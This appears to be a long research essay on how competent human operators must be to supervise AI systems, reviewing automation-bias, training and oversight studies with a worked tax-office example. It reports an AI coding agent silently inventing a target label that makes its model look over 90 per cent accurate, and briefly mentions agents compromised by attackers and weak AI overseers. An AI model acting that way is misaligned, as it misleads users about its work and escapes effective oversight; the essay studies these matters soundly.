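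People without lawyers often fall between the two. A tenant who relies on a chatbot to fight an eviction mainly risks her own home. A father who uses one in a custody case also puts his child's interests at risk. If either files invented court decisions, as many people who represent themselves have done, the other side has to pay someone to look for them and the judge loses time. Courts can limit this harm without banning chatbots, for instance by requiring everyone to confirm that the cases they cite exist.

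Certification would also leave users to judge whether it covers their case. Suppose a regulator certifies an assistant for disputes over residential leases, and a woman who lives above her shop uses it to answer an eviction notice. Her lease is commercial, so different rules apply. Unless the assistant asks about the lease, she has to notice for herself that the test did not cover cases like hers.

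## Whether more competent operators catch more errors

The strict view assumes that skilled clerks find errors that unskilled ones would miss. Bainbridge and Green doubt that even skilled people supervise machines well. If the detection rate hardly depends on the clerk's skill, the tax office gains little from hiring better clerks and should spend the money on a better system.

Researchers can measure a detection rate only if they know which outputs are wrong, so many plant errors and count how often people correct them. They have studied experience in the field, training about AI, and skill in using it, mostly with doctors or students. In the tax office, the veteran has experience in the field, and her colleague fresh from the AI course has training about AI.

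### Experience in the field

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

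| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital could not have told from those cases who was competent. The last column shows how often radiologists chose the right category despite a wrong suggestion, which is close to a detection rate. In these cases, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that he was surprised to see highly experienced radiologists affected at all.

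The radiologists in this experiment saw a suggestion for every image, so the figures compare right advice with wrong advice and don't show how they would have done alone. The AI system was also simulated, and 30 per cent of its suggestions in the main set were wrong. A good product would make fewer errors, and people may check less closely when errors are rare. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a signal rather than proof, and judges that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

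*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study, found a much stronger effect of experience. The researchers gave 15 invented breast-imaging cases to 20 doctors training to be radiologists. Ten were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each case came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and the researchers made about half of the estimates wrong.

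The junior residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimates were correct, but in only 45.3 per cent when they were wrong. The senior residents' results hardly changed, at 90.7 and 89.3 per cent. In the cancer cases, wrong estimates cut the juniors' share of right decisions from 92 to 48 per cent.

These senior residents were still in training, yet they resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The residents read written reports rather than images, so somebody had already noticed the suspicious signs for them. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points and appeared in every second case, which gave the residents good reason to be wary. The residents answered online without supervision,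 so they could take their time or look things up.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also distinguishes recognising an error from acting on it. When the estimate was wrong but residents had graded the case correctly, they still followed the AI system's advice on what to do next in 19.4 per cent of cases. This is like the clerk seeing that the nurse's log contains trips from home and releasing the draft anyway. But the juniors graded only 44 per cent of the cancers correctly even when the estimate was right, so part of their problem was that they did not yet know enough.

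*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans, with and without an AI system's marks. On scans where the marks were false alarms, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the marks. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

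Not every study finds that more competent operators catch more errors. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* concerns Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Some examiners changed their decisions for the worse after wrong AI advice, with no statistically significant difference between experts and other examiners.

All these studies are small, and researchers can't randomly assign people ten years of experience, so experienced doctors may differ from beginners in other ways, for example because weaker doctors have left the specialty. But the pattern fits the idea that operators need their own answer to compare with the machine's. Unlike her colleague, the tax office's veteran has such an answer as soon as she looks at the log.

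### Training in AI

Many employers respond to automation bias with a course on AI. In Pakistan, between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran the most cited trial of doctors who had taken such a course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the outputs critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent in each of the trial's two groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

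Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. These averages cover all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points.

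The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to flawed advice. It cannot show whether training helps, because its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, required all participants to be trained, leaving no untrained group for comparison. The trained doctors scored 73 per cent with the flawed advice. If untrained doctors would have scored 60 per cent with the same advice, the training raised scores by 13 points. If they would also have scored 73 per cent, it had no effect on this kind of error.

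In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), final-year high school students solved mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half of the time. Some of them, chosen at random, first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. Overall, the students adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make its readers ignore more of the correct suggestions.

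That result is weak evidence against training in general. *High school students' over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, reports 36 participants, too few to reveal anything but a large effect. Reading a text is also much less training than a 20-hour course.

A two-hour workshop did better in a study of 116 pupils in grades 8 and 9. Two days later, the 76 pupils who had attended gave better answers to science questions than the 40 who had not, and they judged more accurately whether an AI system's answers were correct. The pupils' own ratings of their AI knowledge did not predict how well they did, so a self-rating questionnaire may be a poor way to test clerks. Results from teenagers answering science questions may also not apply to professionals who check cases for a living.

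*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) found that users' existing knowledge mattered more than training. Sycophancy here is an AI system's tendency to agree with what its user already believes. Participants ranked items for a survival scenario, consulted an assistant and then gave a final ranking. An AI-literacy lesson did not significantly affect the accuracy of the final rankings, but the accuracy of the initial rankings predicted how accurate the final ones were. People who began with better rankings also received better advice, and the advice was worse when the assistant repeated more of the user's errors.

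A clerk's questions can raise the system's error rate, which the break-even calculation treats as fixed. If he asks how much the nurse can deduct for her 40-mile drive to work, he has already assumed that she can deduct it, and the system may supply a figure without correcting him. If his questions raised the error rate from 5 to 7 per cent, the break-even detection rate would rise from 0.71 to about 0.79. This applies only when the clerk converses with the system, since the first draft comes straight from the nurse's documents.

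Surveys of how much people know about AI also give mixed results. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people with higher AI literacy checked outputs more and were less ready to suspend their own judgement. But the paper found no reliable evidence that literacy protected people from the influence of an assistant that presented itself as socially intelligent, and it cautions that its design could not rule out such protection.

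A general course may achieve so little partly because it addresses only some causes of error. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. A general course on AI teaches the clerk neither the commuting rule nor this system's weak spots.

### Warnings at the moment of use

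More specific information seems to help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 175 university students classified tissue samples for a made-up disease with an AI system's help. The researchers told some students how often the system was right or wrong and told others nothing. As the title states, the warned students adopted less of the system's bias. Nobody could have had expertise in the disease, so the benefit did not depend on field knowledge.

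The Pakistani team then tested warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and saw an accuracy rating for each case with a red, amber or green light. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different developers.

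The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the two warnings always came together, the trial cannot separate their effects. It also doesn't show what the physicians did when a light turned red. Some may have reworked the diagnosis from the patient's symptoms. Others may just have trusted the light instead of ChatGPT, and so relied on several machines rather than one.

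The distinction matters when the light is wrong. Language models can make the same mistakes, and if all three rated a bad recommendation highly, a green light could discourage a doctor from checking further. In the tax office, three systems trained on the same careless returns might all approve the nurse's commuting costs. A clerk who relies on the light would then release the draft faster than before.

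The trial still supports the idea that organisations can improve checking without finding better people. Every physician had taken the same kind of training, yet those with the warning lights did better. But because the participants were all physicians, the trial doesn't show whether the lights would help an office clerk who has no field knowledge to use when a light turns red.

### Skill in using AI

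People also learn to work with AI systems by using them, and this skill differs from knowledge of a field or what a course teaches. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied this skill in about 27,000 conversations between anonymous users and ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025. AI models sorted the conversations into four levels of user fluency, from minimal to high, and judged whether something had gone wrong. A failure counted as invisible if the conversation appeared to end well but didn't meet the user's needs.

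In the least fluent group, 85.6 per cent of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1 per cent in the most fluent group. Fluent users refined their requests and challenged answers, while the least fluent mostly accepted what they got. Fluent users also encountered failures in more of their conversations (64 per cent against 24 per cent), apparently because they attempted harder tasks.

These percentages exaggerate the practical gap because the groups had very different numbers of failures. Per 100 conversations, the least fluent users had about 21 with an entirely invisible failure, and the most fluent had about 14. If conversations with both visible and invisible failures also count, the figures are about 21 and 26. Fluent users may therefore not have fewer unnoticed failures, even though they are more likely to notice any given one.

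The method is also somewhat circular. The models judged fluency partly by whether users objected to answers, and those same objections make a failure visible. A person who spotted an error, said nothing and corrected it in her own document would look like a passive user with an invisible failure. Potts and Sudhof found that fluency still predicted visible failures and overall success after they controlled for conversation length and task difficulty. But they had no measure of what users knew about the subject, so they couldn't tell whether someone objected to a tax answer because she was good with chatbots or because she knew tax law.

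*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. They thought aloud as they worked with an AI coding agent. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent would invent a substitute label, for example by treating employees with certain working patterns as leavers, and then use the same patterns to predict that label. The model appeared to be more than 90 per cent accurate, but it was only reproducing the agent's assumption.

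Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of the 11 participants who made them noticed it, although four counted as experts in data science. Only two participants recognised or avoided the problem, and both were data scientists. When asked to explain their own work, experts scored 51 per cent on average and novices 22 per cent. Three of the eight experts scored zero. They had handed most of the work to the agent and could not say afterwards what it had done.

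How people worked mattered at least as much as what they knew. Those who kept more decisions for themselves understood the result better but finished less of it, and the novices' work was more complete than the experts'. An employer who judged the 20 participants by how finished their work looked would have preferred several of those who understood it least. Asking participants how they worked with AI would not have helped much either, because seven of the 12 novices had described themselves as more involved than they were in the session. Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

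Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without using AI. About 70 per cent noticed that it wrongly left out employees who did not use a certain tool, an error that was plain from the text. Nobody noticed that it included an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean, although there was almost no correlation in the data. To find that second error, participants had to compare a statement with the evidence for it. Checking the note beside the nurse's deduction requires the same kind of comparison, because the note can sound reasonable to anyone who doesn't open the log.

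The think-aloud study included only 20 people, all from one company, and relied on self-reported expertise, so it is more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Technical knowledge can even mislead people. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that technical experts were sometimes less likely than beginners to notice that an attacker had compromised an agent.

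### What could serve as a threshold

The strongest case is for requiring operators to know the field well enough to handle the case without the system. Radiologists, residents and readers of brain scans all resisted wrong advice better when they had more field knowledge, and people without it often had no answer of their own to replace a wrong one. The requirement should be for knowledge of the particular kind of case. The senior residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging, whereas thirty years of work on company accounts would not teach a tax clerk the rule on nurses' commuting.

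The experts who could not explain their own models show that field knowledge alone is not enough, so the office also has reason to make checking a required practice. A clerk could add up the deductible miles before opening the draft, then compare his figure with the system's. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that several studies recommend a similar practice for doctors, writing down their initial decision before seeing the AI output. However, the evidence that active checkers catch more errors is mostly correlational. The office would also have to watch what clerks do rather than ask them.

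The evidence for a certificate from a general AI course is much weaker. None of these trials compared trained with untrained professionals, and the comparisons among students gave conflicting results. An office can still require a course because it is cheap and may help. But the certificate is poor evidence that a clerk will catch errors, and it should not replace knowledge of tax law. The office can partly make up for what the course leaves out by telling clerks how often the system has been wrong and on which kinds of return.

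Years of experience are also only a rough guide to the detection rate. Suppose the office's clerks caught errors as often as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment corrected wrong suggestions. This is only an illustration, because the tasks differ. Of the original model's 50 errors in 1,000 returns, an inexperienced clerk would catch about 10, and the office would lose $51,000. The veteran would catch about 23, well short of the break-even rate of 71 per cent, and the office would still lose $25,000. A clerk who did as well as the senior residents, at 89 per cent, would make the office a profit but narrowly miss the 90 per cent that protects its clients.

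## Whether a more capable system needs a more competent operator

A clerk who is competent to operate a tax office's present system may not be competent to operate the one it buys next year. A better system makes fewer errors for the clerk to catch, but they may be harder to spot, and the office will probably give the system harder work. Whether the clerk needs to be more or less competent depends largely on how the office uses the new system.

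### When the system is better than the person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. On average, people did better with the system than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call a small difference.

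That average combines two opposite results. The combination outperformed both people and the system by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the system alone when the system was better. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's answer, so people who were worse at the task than the system were evidently overruling it when it was right.

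One group of researchers had people do different tasks with the same kind of screen and a system that was right 73 per cent of the time. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the system. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the system, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, although the experiments did not test this directly.

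Most of those systems were older kinds of AI. For a successor study of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the papers and extract the figures, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI system alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

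The agents may have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The two averages also come from different tasks, so they don't show that people are getting worse at working with AI. But the same pattern appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of experiments.

The break-even formula leaves out this problem because it assumes that the clerk never spoils a correct return. Suppose that a clerk catches 80 per cent of the system's errors but also introduces an error into 2 per cent of the correct returns. With the original model, which makes 50 errors in 1,000 returns, he corrects 40 and spoils 19, which reduces the number of wrong returns from 50 to 29. With the better model, which makes ten errors, the same clerk corrects eight and spoils about 20, which raises the number of wrong returns from ten to about 22.

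In general, if the clerk spoils a share *f* of correct returns, his review reduces the number of errors only when:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

As before, *e* is the system's error rate and *d* is the clerk's detection rate. For a clerk who catches 80 per cent of errors, *f* must stay below about 4.2 per cent with the original model and below about 0.8 per cent with the better one. As the system improves, a competent operator increasingly needs to know when to leave an output alone.

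The better model is still less demanding of the clerk overall, as long as he rarely makes unnecessary changes. At $2,000 per error, the cap of $10 per return allows five wrong returns in 1,000. A clerk who introduces errors into three correct returns can miss only two of the model's errors, so he has to catch 48 of the original model's 50 but only eight of the better model's ten. The office could help prevent unnecessary changes by asking him to name the document or rule behind every correction.

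It could also stop asking the clerk and the system to answer the same question. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI systems handled different parts of a task, although such a comparison can't establish the cause. For example, the clerk might phone the nurse to find out which hospital trips began at home, while the system does the addition.

### What physicians add to a language model

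The best series of experiments on how professionals work with models that may be better at the job than they are comes from medicine. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their ordinary reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

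The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent.

Physicians with access to GPT-4 could in principle have matched its score by copying its answers. They may have scored lower because they worded their questions poorly, held on to a first guess, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted it. As Sánchez points out, the trial tested none of these explanations. The comparison also favoured the model somewhat, because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, while the physicians wrote their own.

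Later trials found clearer benefits. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it gave it second, compared with 75 per cent for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. A better procedure may therefore recover much of what physicians lost in Goh's trial, though the cases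 and systems also differed.

A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a larger trial with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. In the trial, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. AI assistance improved the plans, but the physicians still scored below the strongest models alone. When physicians used the assistant, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans.

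Wu's physicians would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant, if they had adopted every recommendation it gave them. They evidently knew things that it had left out. Their main failing was leaving out good advice, whereas the physicians in the Pakistani trial accepted bad advice. An operator has to avoid both mistakes, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. A general warning to distrust the system, for example, might have led Wu's physicians to leave out even more good advice.

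### Errors that are harder to see

Wu and colleagues also warn that more capable systems can increase risk, because people come to trust them and the harmful errors that remain are harder to detect. This is a reasonable inference and not a finding, since their trial did not measure whether physicians missed more errors as the model improved. They did find that more than 80 per cent of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test.

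Omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. A tax clerk reviewing a nurse's AI-drafted return can compare her deduction with her mileage log, but to notice a missing allowance he has to know roughly what a complete return would contain. A clerk who knows little tax law can do useful work while the system still makes arithmetic mistakes, but may have almost nothing to contribute once omissions are its only mistakes.

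A clerk also gets less practice at finding errors when the system is better. If he reviews 20 returns a day, he comes across an error about once a day with the original model and about once a week with the better one. Most experiments on automation bias plant errors far more often, so they may overstate how alert he would stay.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes conditions closer to ordinary use in one respect, because the physicians' invitations did not disclose that some of the language model's answers and citations were wrong. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions with the model's help. The researchers drew their sample from a set of questions on which the model was right about 86 per cent of the time. The model made physicians more accurate overall but also led to false reliance. Average accuracy can therefore rise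 even when operators do worse on some cases.

### Capable models and inexperienced users

A capable model can greatly raise beginners' scores. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on three written cases of joint and immune disease. Those with GPT-4o gave the correct main diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those with traditional resources.

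*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar levelling among 28 physicians who diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. Before seeing a model's suggestions, blood specialists did significantly better than physicians who had just finished their training. Afterwards, the researchers found no significant differences between experience levels. But with only seven physicians at each level, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

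These results support the idea that a more capable system needs a less competent operator, at least when the case is clearly described. They don't show that the students or junior physicians could catch the model's errors, since a student who copies all of its answers will be right as often as the model is and learn nothing from its mistakes.

The results for the general public were very different. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford published a randomised study in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios for it, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R. They then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong and what to do, using either one of the models or whatever they would normally use at home.

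The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The models alone chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2 per cent for people using them, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026). People with a model did no better than the control group, who mostly searched the web.

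University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often did not know which facts a model needed, and that the models often mixed good recommendations with poor ones. One participant described an hour of severe stomach pains but left out where they were and how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, although the full scenario pointed to gallstones. Two others described the same signs of bleeding around the brain, but the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who called it "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room.

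About half the mistakes appeared to come from what users did or didn't type, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times article. Most participants had no medical training, whereas the rheumatology students, who also worked from written cases, had some idea which details mattered. The user of a capable model therefore still needs skill in describing the problem, even before any skill in checking the answer. For example, a taxpayer who asks a chatbot how much mileage she can deduct, without mentioning that most of her trips start at home, could get a wrong answer even if the chatbot can state the commuting rule correctly.

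Bean doubts that this burden should fall on users. He points out that doctors ask questions and that chatbots could do the same. The participants' illnesses were also invented, and developers have since replaced the models they used. OpenAI told the newspaper that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

Newer models still often give advice before the patient has answered any questions. In July 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues) tested three models on four invented patients whose first messages were vague. In nine of the 12 combinations, the model's first reply included self-care advice. One patient wrote that he was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. He had diabetes and had skipped his insulin, but none of the models asked whether he had a chronic illness or took any medicine.

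Hua and colleagues then instructed the models to ask, before giving advice, about the facts most likely to change how urgent the case was. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies included self-care advice, but only one model asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicine at the start. The test used four patients and one run per combination, so it can show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

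The instruction reduces what patients need to know but increases what the deployer needs to know, because someone has to write the questions and check whether the model asks them. Similarly, if the tax office's intake form asks every client how many employers she has, whoever wrote the form had to know that the number matters, so the nurse doesn't need to.

### Longer tasks and too little review

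Developers also give more capable systems longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and roughly one hour at 80 per cent.

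At the 50 per cent horizon, the operator must review work that would take a skilled person more than a full day, and that is as likely to have failed as to have succeeded. Even hour-long tasks fail one time in five. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have results that a program can score, which makes them easier to check than much office work. The estimate for the longest tasks is uncertain because METR has few tasks of that length.

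The longer task also demands a different kind of competence. A clerk can check a tax return with one payslip by redoing it. If an agent prepares the accounts of a shipping company, an early decision about which country taxes a ship may affect hundreds of later entries, each of which looks correct by itself. The reviewer has to find that decision and know enough to question it.

People can still improve on AI systems in long, specialised tasks. In *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026), 29 teams spent ten days on data science problems, such as predicting which patients would return to hospital, and could use any AI tools they liked. Eight teams did better than the strongest AI system working alone, and the strongest solutions combined human judgement with AI assistance.

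But the competition does not show that every person in charge would have helped. The median team scored 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.510 for the best AI system alone, partly because teams got no points for problems they skipped. The AI agents, however, had only ten minutes per problem, and the organisers had designed the problems to reward industry knowledge. With more time, an agent might have ranked higher, and a team would then have needed more skill to improve on it.

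Many systems also produce more work than anyone can review. Suppose the tax office's clerk can review 1,000 returns in a season and catches 90 per cent of the errors in them. The original model makes 50 errors in 1,000 returns and he misses five, for an expected loss to clients of $10 per return, right at the cap. The office then buys the better model, takes on 10,000 returns and keeps the same clerk. The model makes 100 errors. If he reviews a random tenth of the returns, he sees about ten errors and catches nine. The other 91 go uncorrected, and the expected loss rises to about $18 per return, although the office would see no drop in the model's accuracy or the clerk's catch rate.

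He could do better by choosing which returns to review. If the 1,000 most doubtful returns contained 70 of the errors, he would catch 63 and leave 37, for an expected loss of about $7. But somebody has to recognise the doubtful returns without reading all of them, which requires knowing where the model fails. The office must keep that knowledge current, because errors may appear in different places after the model is updated.

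Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people adjust their supervision in real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for permission before many actions. New users let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with experience of about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

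Experienced users thus seem to stop approving every step and to intervene when something looks wrong. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would call this a move from approver towards observer, although these users can still take over. This may be a sensible use of attention, since a person who has clicked "approve" a hundred times probably no longer reads what he is approving. It could also be growing complacency. Anthropic's data can't separate the two, because they show how often people interrupted the agent but not what share of its errors they caught. The data also measure experience with Claude Code rather than skill in programming, and they come from the company that sells the product.

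An office could use another AI system for some of the reviewing. Wu and colleagues found that several models working together could reduce harmful errors, but the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that weaker AI overseers do worse as the gap between them and the system they oversee grows, by amounts that vary with the task. An office that upgrades its drafting system and keeps an old one as its checker may therefore become less safe. The head would have to notice this, which again requires competence in someone other than the clerk.

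### Skills that fade with use

A clerk can also become less competent while the threshold stays the same. Bainbridge predicted that people who only watch a machine lose the skill to take over from it, and researchers have looked for this effect with AI.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and after the introduction they used AI in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

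If the doctors lost skill, they lost it quickly, because the study covered only about three months on each side of the change. But the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, so something else may also have changed, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations per day. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved before without it, which suggests that another factor was involved. The study is a serious warning about skill loss, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline.

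A second danger is that beginners never acquire the skill. In an experiment for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and those who had written the code by hand scored 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill an operator most needs when reviewing an AI system's work. The assistant saved about two minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

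Engineers who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who handed it the whole task. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The experiment was also small, and it measured learning straight after a single session, so it does not show how engineers with and without AI would compare after a year, when those with AI might have worked on many more problems. The customer-support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study did seem to keep some of what they had learned from their assistant.

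In the tax office, neither effect would show up in the results while the drafts were good. The head could adapt Bainbridge's remedy by having each clerk prepare some returns by hand every week and compare them with the system's drafts. The clerks would stay in practice, and the office would learn what share of the system's errors they can still find.

### When the threshold falls and when it rises

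The case for a lower threshold is strongest when an office handles the same kind of tax return as before and changes only the model. If tests on its own clients' returns show fewer errors of every serious kind, the office can accept a clerk who catches a smaller share of the errors and still protect its clients as well as before. It should still replace a clerk who often introduces errors into correct returns, even if he was useful with the old model. If the tests show fewer errors overall but more on nurses' returns, the threshold for checking nurses' returns rises.

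The case for a higher threshold is strongest when the office uses the better model to take on work it used to refuse. An error in a shipping company's accounts costs more than one in a nurse's return, and fewer people can find it. The model's good record on payslips doesn't show that the office's current clerks can supervise the new work. The office should ask whether they could do much of that work themselves and, if not, who could.

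The question is harder to answer when errors become both rarer and subtler. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors, but the clerk's detection rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent. He used to miss ten errors out of 50, and now he misses ten out of 25. The clients are as safe as before, and the office gains only the time he saves on corrections. If his detection rate fell below 60 per cent, the clients would be worse off with the more accurate model unless the office found a more competent clerk. The head cannot work out the clerk's new detection rate from the model's error rate or the clerk's old test results, so the head has to test him again with the new model.

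## How the standard differs between fields of work

A tax office that buys a new AI model usually doesn't have to retest its clerks, though its head may do so out of prudence. A company that runs driverless minibuses in Germany must have a qualified engineer to supervise them and loses its permit if it has none. A programmer who submits AI-written code to the open-source project LLVM needs no qualification but must be able to answer questions about the code. Differences in risk explain some of this variation, and much of the rest seems to come from rules that are older than AI.

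### Four features of the work

An output is easy to check if a skilled person with the available material and time can tell whether it is right. The nurse's mileage is easy to check, but a prediction of tax fraud is not.

Harm can be undone if the victim can get back what she lost. A taxpayer can recover an overpayment, but money can't restore a patient's health.

A system's speed matters relative to how quickly its supervisor can intervene. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in a second, so a supervisor in a distant control room can't save a child who runs into the road. But the supervisor has plenty of time to decide whether a car that has already stopped may drive on.

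Fields differ in whether the people affected have agreed to the risk. A patient can often refuse a treatment that an AI system recommends, but a pedestrian has no say in which cars pass her. Agreement can also be partial. Investors accept that they may lose money to a better-informed trader, but not to one who manipulates the price.

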